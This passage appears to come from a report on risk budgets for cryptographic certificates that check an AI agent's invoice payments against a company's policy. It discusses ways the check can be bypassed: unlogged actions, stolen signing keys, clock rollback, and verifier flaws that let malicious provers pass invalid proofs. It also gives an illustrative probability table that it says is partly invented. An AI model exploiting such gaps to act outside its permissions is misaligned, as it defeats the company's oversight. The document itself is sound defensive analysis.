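The first practical term, ε_tc, is the chance that an action happens without appearing in the log. In the company, this could happen if an old accounting script still has its own login to the bank. ε_dep is the chance that a decision depended on an undeclared input, such as an exchange rate from a website. ε_clock is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards, which could make an expired permission look valid. Longer keys reduce the cryptographic terms but not these three.

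Rhodes and Kang give no values for the practical terms, but they show how a company can control their largest assumption, that the log is complete. The log is complete if only one component can change anything, if that component must get a signed receipt from the recorder before each change, and if nobody has compromised the recorder's key. The company can therefore search for every account and program that can move money, instead of asking vaguely whether its log is complete.

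The sum has no term for theft of the gateway's or recorder's signing key, because the theorem assumes that neither key is stolen. All three practical terms could be zero while a thief with the gateway's key approves any payment. The bound also has no term for a bad policy, since it covers only whether the agent stayed within its permissions. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's proof sketches also include terms for some risks but not others. Their bound on replay attacks adds a term ε_gateway for a gateway that fails to keep track of used one-time numbers, but they mention the risk that the circuit doesn't match the policy without giving it a term. A company that adopts either bound has to add the missing terms itself.

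For the invoice system, a budget for one year might look like this. Only the first number comes from a theorem, and it also depends on the assumption that an attacker computes 10¹² hashes per second against 100-bit certificates. The others are invented to show the method.

| Term | What goes wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | an attacker forges a proof by grinding | 1 in 40 billion |
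| Cryptography | a hardness assumption fails | 1 in 100,000 |
| Implementation | an attacker has a usable flaw in the circuit or verifier | 1 in 1,000 |
| Compiler | the compiled policy differs from the written one | 1 in 2,000 |
| Policy | the written policy allows a payment the company would refuse | 1 in 100 |
| Deployment | a payment avoids the check, or someone steals a key | 1 in 200 |

The total is about 1 in 60. If 1 per cent of submitted invoices are bad, at most about 1 in 6,000 accepted invoices would be one the company would refuse. A review that halved the policy term would remove a risk of 1 in 200, while more bits of security would remove a risk of 1 in 40 billion.

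### Which terms anyone can estimate

The company can calculate the grinding term from the parameters and an assumed attacker. Its only evidence for the hardness assumptions is the record of failed attacks, which it can't convert into a yearly probability.

Two independent audits of the same code give some information about the implementation term, which collections of known bugs can't supply. If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, the teams have found 14 flaws. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 40 per cent of all flaws. If its 8 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, that suggests 20 flaws, with 6 still undiscovered. This method, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Some are harder to find and escape both teams, so the true number is probably higher.

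A company may also attribute a flaw to the wrong component. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical flaw in a library for programs that run on the zkVM OpenVM. The proof system was sound, but a malicious prover could make any program that used the library accept false equations between elliptic-curve pairings. An audit of the zkVM's circuits alone would not protect a policy program that relied on this library.

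For the compiler term, the company can translate the policy with two different compilers and compare the results on many invoices. If the company uses a zkVM, it also needs evidence that the machine runs instructions according to their specification. Chaliasos and colleagues treat this property as separate from soundness.

The policy term is easier to measure for ordinary invoices. If accountants review 3,000 randomly chosen past invoices and agree with the compiled policy every time, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they would disagree with it on fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar invoices. This estimate doesn't cover invoices from an attacker who studies the policy to find an unusual case.

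The company can estimate parts of the deployment term by counting failures. Each month, it can compare its bank statements with its certificate log and count every payment without a certificate as a failure of the check. Key theft is rarer, so the company has to rely more on judgement to estimate it.

### Is the total falsely precise?

One objection to such a budget is that it adds numbers of different kinds. The grinding term is a mathematical bound, while "1 in 1,000" is somebody's opinion. Their sum is no more reliable than the opinion, even though it looks calculated. A vendor could also choose small guesses and advertise the total as proven.

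The objection is right that 0.01651 is too precise a total for the invoice system. If the implementation term could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the total ranges from about 1 in 40 to 1 in 64. But leaving out a term is the same as setting it to zero, which is much less plausible than 1 in 1,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an article on risk assessment, argues that people who must make a choice have to use imprecise and contested probabilities. L2BEAT likewise calls the estimated chances of bugs and compromised operators subjective, but says that users can still calculate with them which arrangement is safest.

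A budget is therefore more useful for comparing safeguards than for certifying a level of safety. Even if every guess in the table is wrong by a factor of 100, the grinding term is still far smaller than the others, so the company should spend any further money on reducing the other terms. The guesses for the policy and deployment terms differ only by a factor of two, so the company needs better data to tell which is larger. The budget should also list the proven bound separately from the estimates, so that nobody thinks the total has been proven.

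### Questions for the company to ask

Gabbay's certificate format identifies the policy and the test to run, but has no fields for bits of security, the security model, or the verifier's software version and audits, so the company should record these in its own list of approved keys. For the invoice of 8,400 pounds, it could require the following answers.

| Question | Acceptable answer |
|---|---|
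| What exactly does the proof establish? | the agent knows two valid signatures for this invoice, under this policy version and one-time number |
| How many bits, and are they proven? | at least 100 proven bits, with any conjectured figure listed separately |
| In which model does the theorem hold? | the random oracle model, with a circuit that the company compiled itself |
| Does it need a secret setup? | no, or the company has checked the finished ceremony and key |
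| Which verifier version checks it? | a current version with no known flaw for this type of proof |
| What did the auditors examine? | the policy, circuit, verifier and key in use now |

Working prototypes don't always meet the first requirement. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's prototype doesn't include the policy's identifier in the public statement, so its certificates don't record which version of the policy the agent satisfied. Even a complete statement describes only the moment of the check. If the company removes a supplier from its approved list an hour later, the payment system should check again before it sends the money.

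Like the Ethereum Foundation (2025), the company should count only proven bits of security and, if the certificate uses recursion, ask for an argument that the merged proofs are sound.

The exact verifier version matters because a fix for one flaw may leave another in place. SP1's developers corrected a faulty jump instruction in version 6.1.0, but EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that a different flaw affected versions 6.0.0 to 6.8.0. When a program passed certain types of proof directly to SP1's Rust verifier, a malicious prover could misstate the dimensions of the data in the proof and might get an invalid proof accepted. A company that upgraded to 6.1.0 and then stopped following the advisories would have remained exposed.

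The company should therefore ask how it will learn about new flaws. Blockworks reports that Avail, a blockchain project that uses SP1, heard about earlier SP1 flaws privately before the public did. A small company that only downloads the software may not get such a warning. Audits also become outdated when the code changes or better tools appear. Chaliasos and Pham, for example, scanned OpenVM again as soon as newer AI models came out.

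How strict the company should be depends on the amount and on whether it can get the money back.

| Payment | Can the company reverse it? | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pounds for stationery | usually, or it can afford the loss | one current verifier and a daily limit |
| 8,400 pounds to a known supplier by bank transfer | sometimes, if it notices quickly | the answers above, a daily limit and a message to both managers |
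| 8,400 pounds in cryptocurrency to a new account | almost never | all of these, a second kind of check and a waiting period |

For a single invoice of 8,400 pounds, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad payment means an expected loss of about 8 pence, which would not justify a second proof system. But an attacker who finds a flaw can keep submitting invoices until someone notices. If the account holds 20 million pounds and the attacker can empty it, a 1-in-1,000 chance of this happening in a year means an expected loss of 20,000 pounds. With a daily limit of 200,000 pounds and three days until someone notices, the attacker gets at most 600,000 pounds, and the expected loss falls to 600 pounds. The limit has to run in a separate program that doesn't depend on the certificate, or the same flaw might disable it too.
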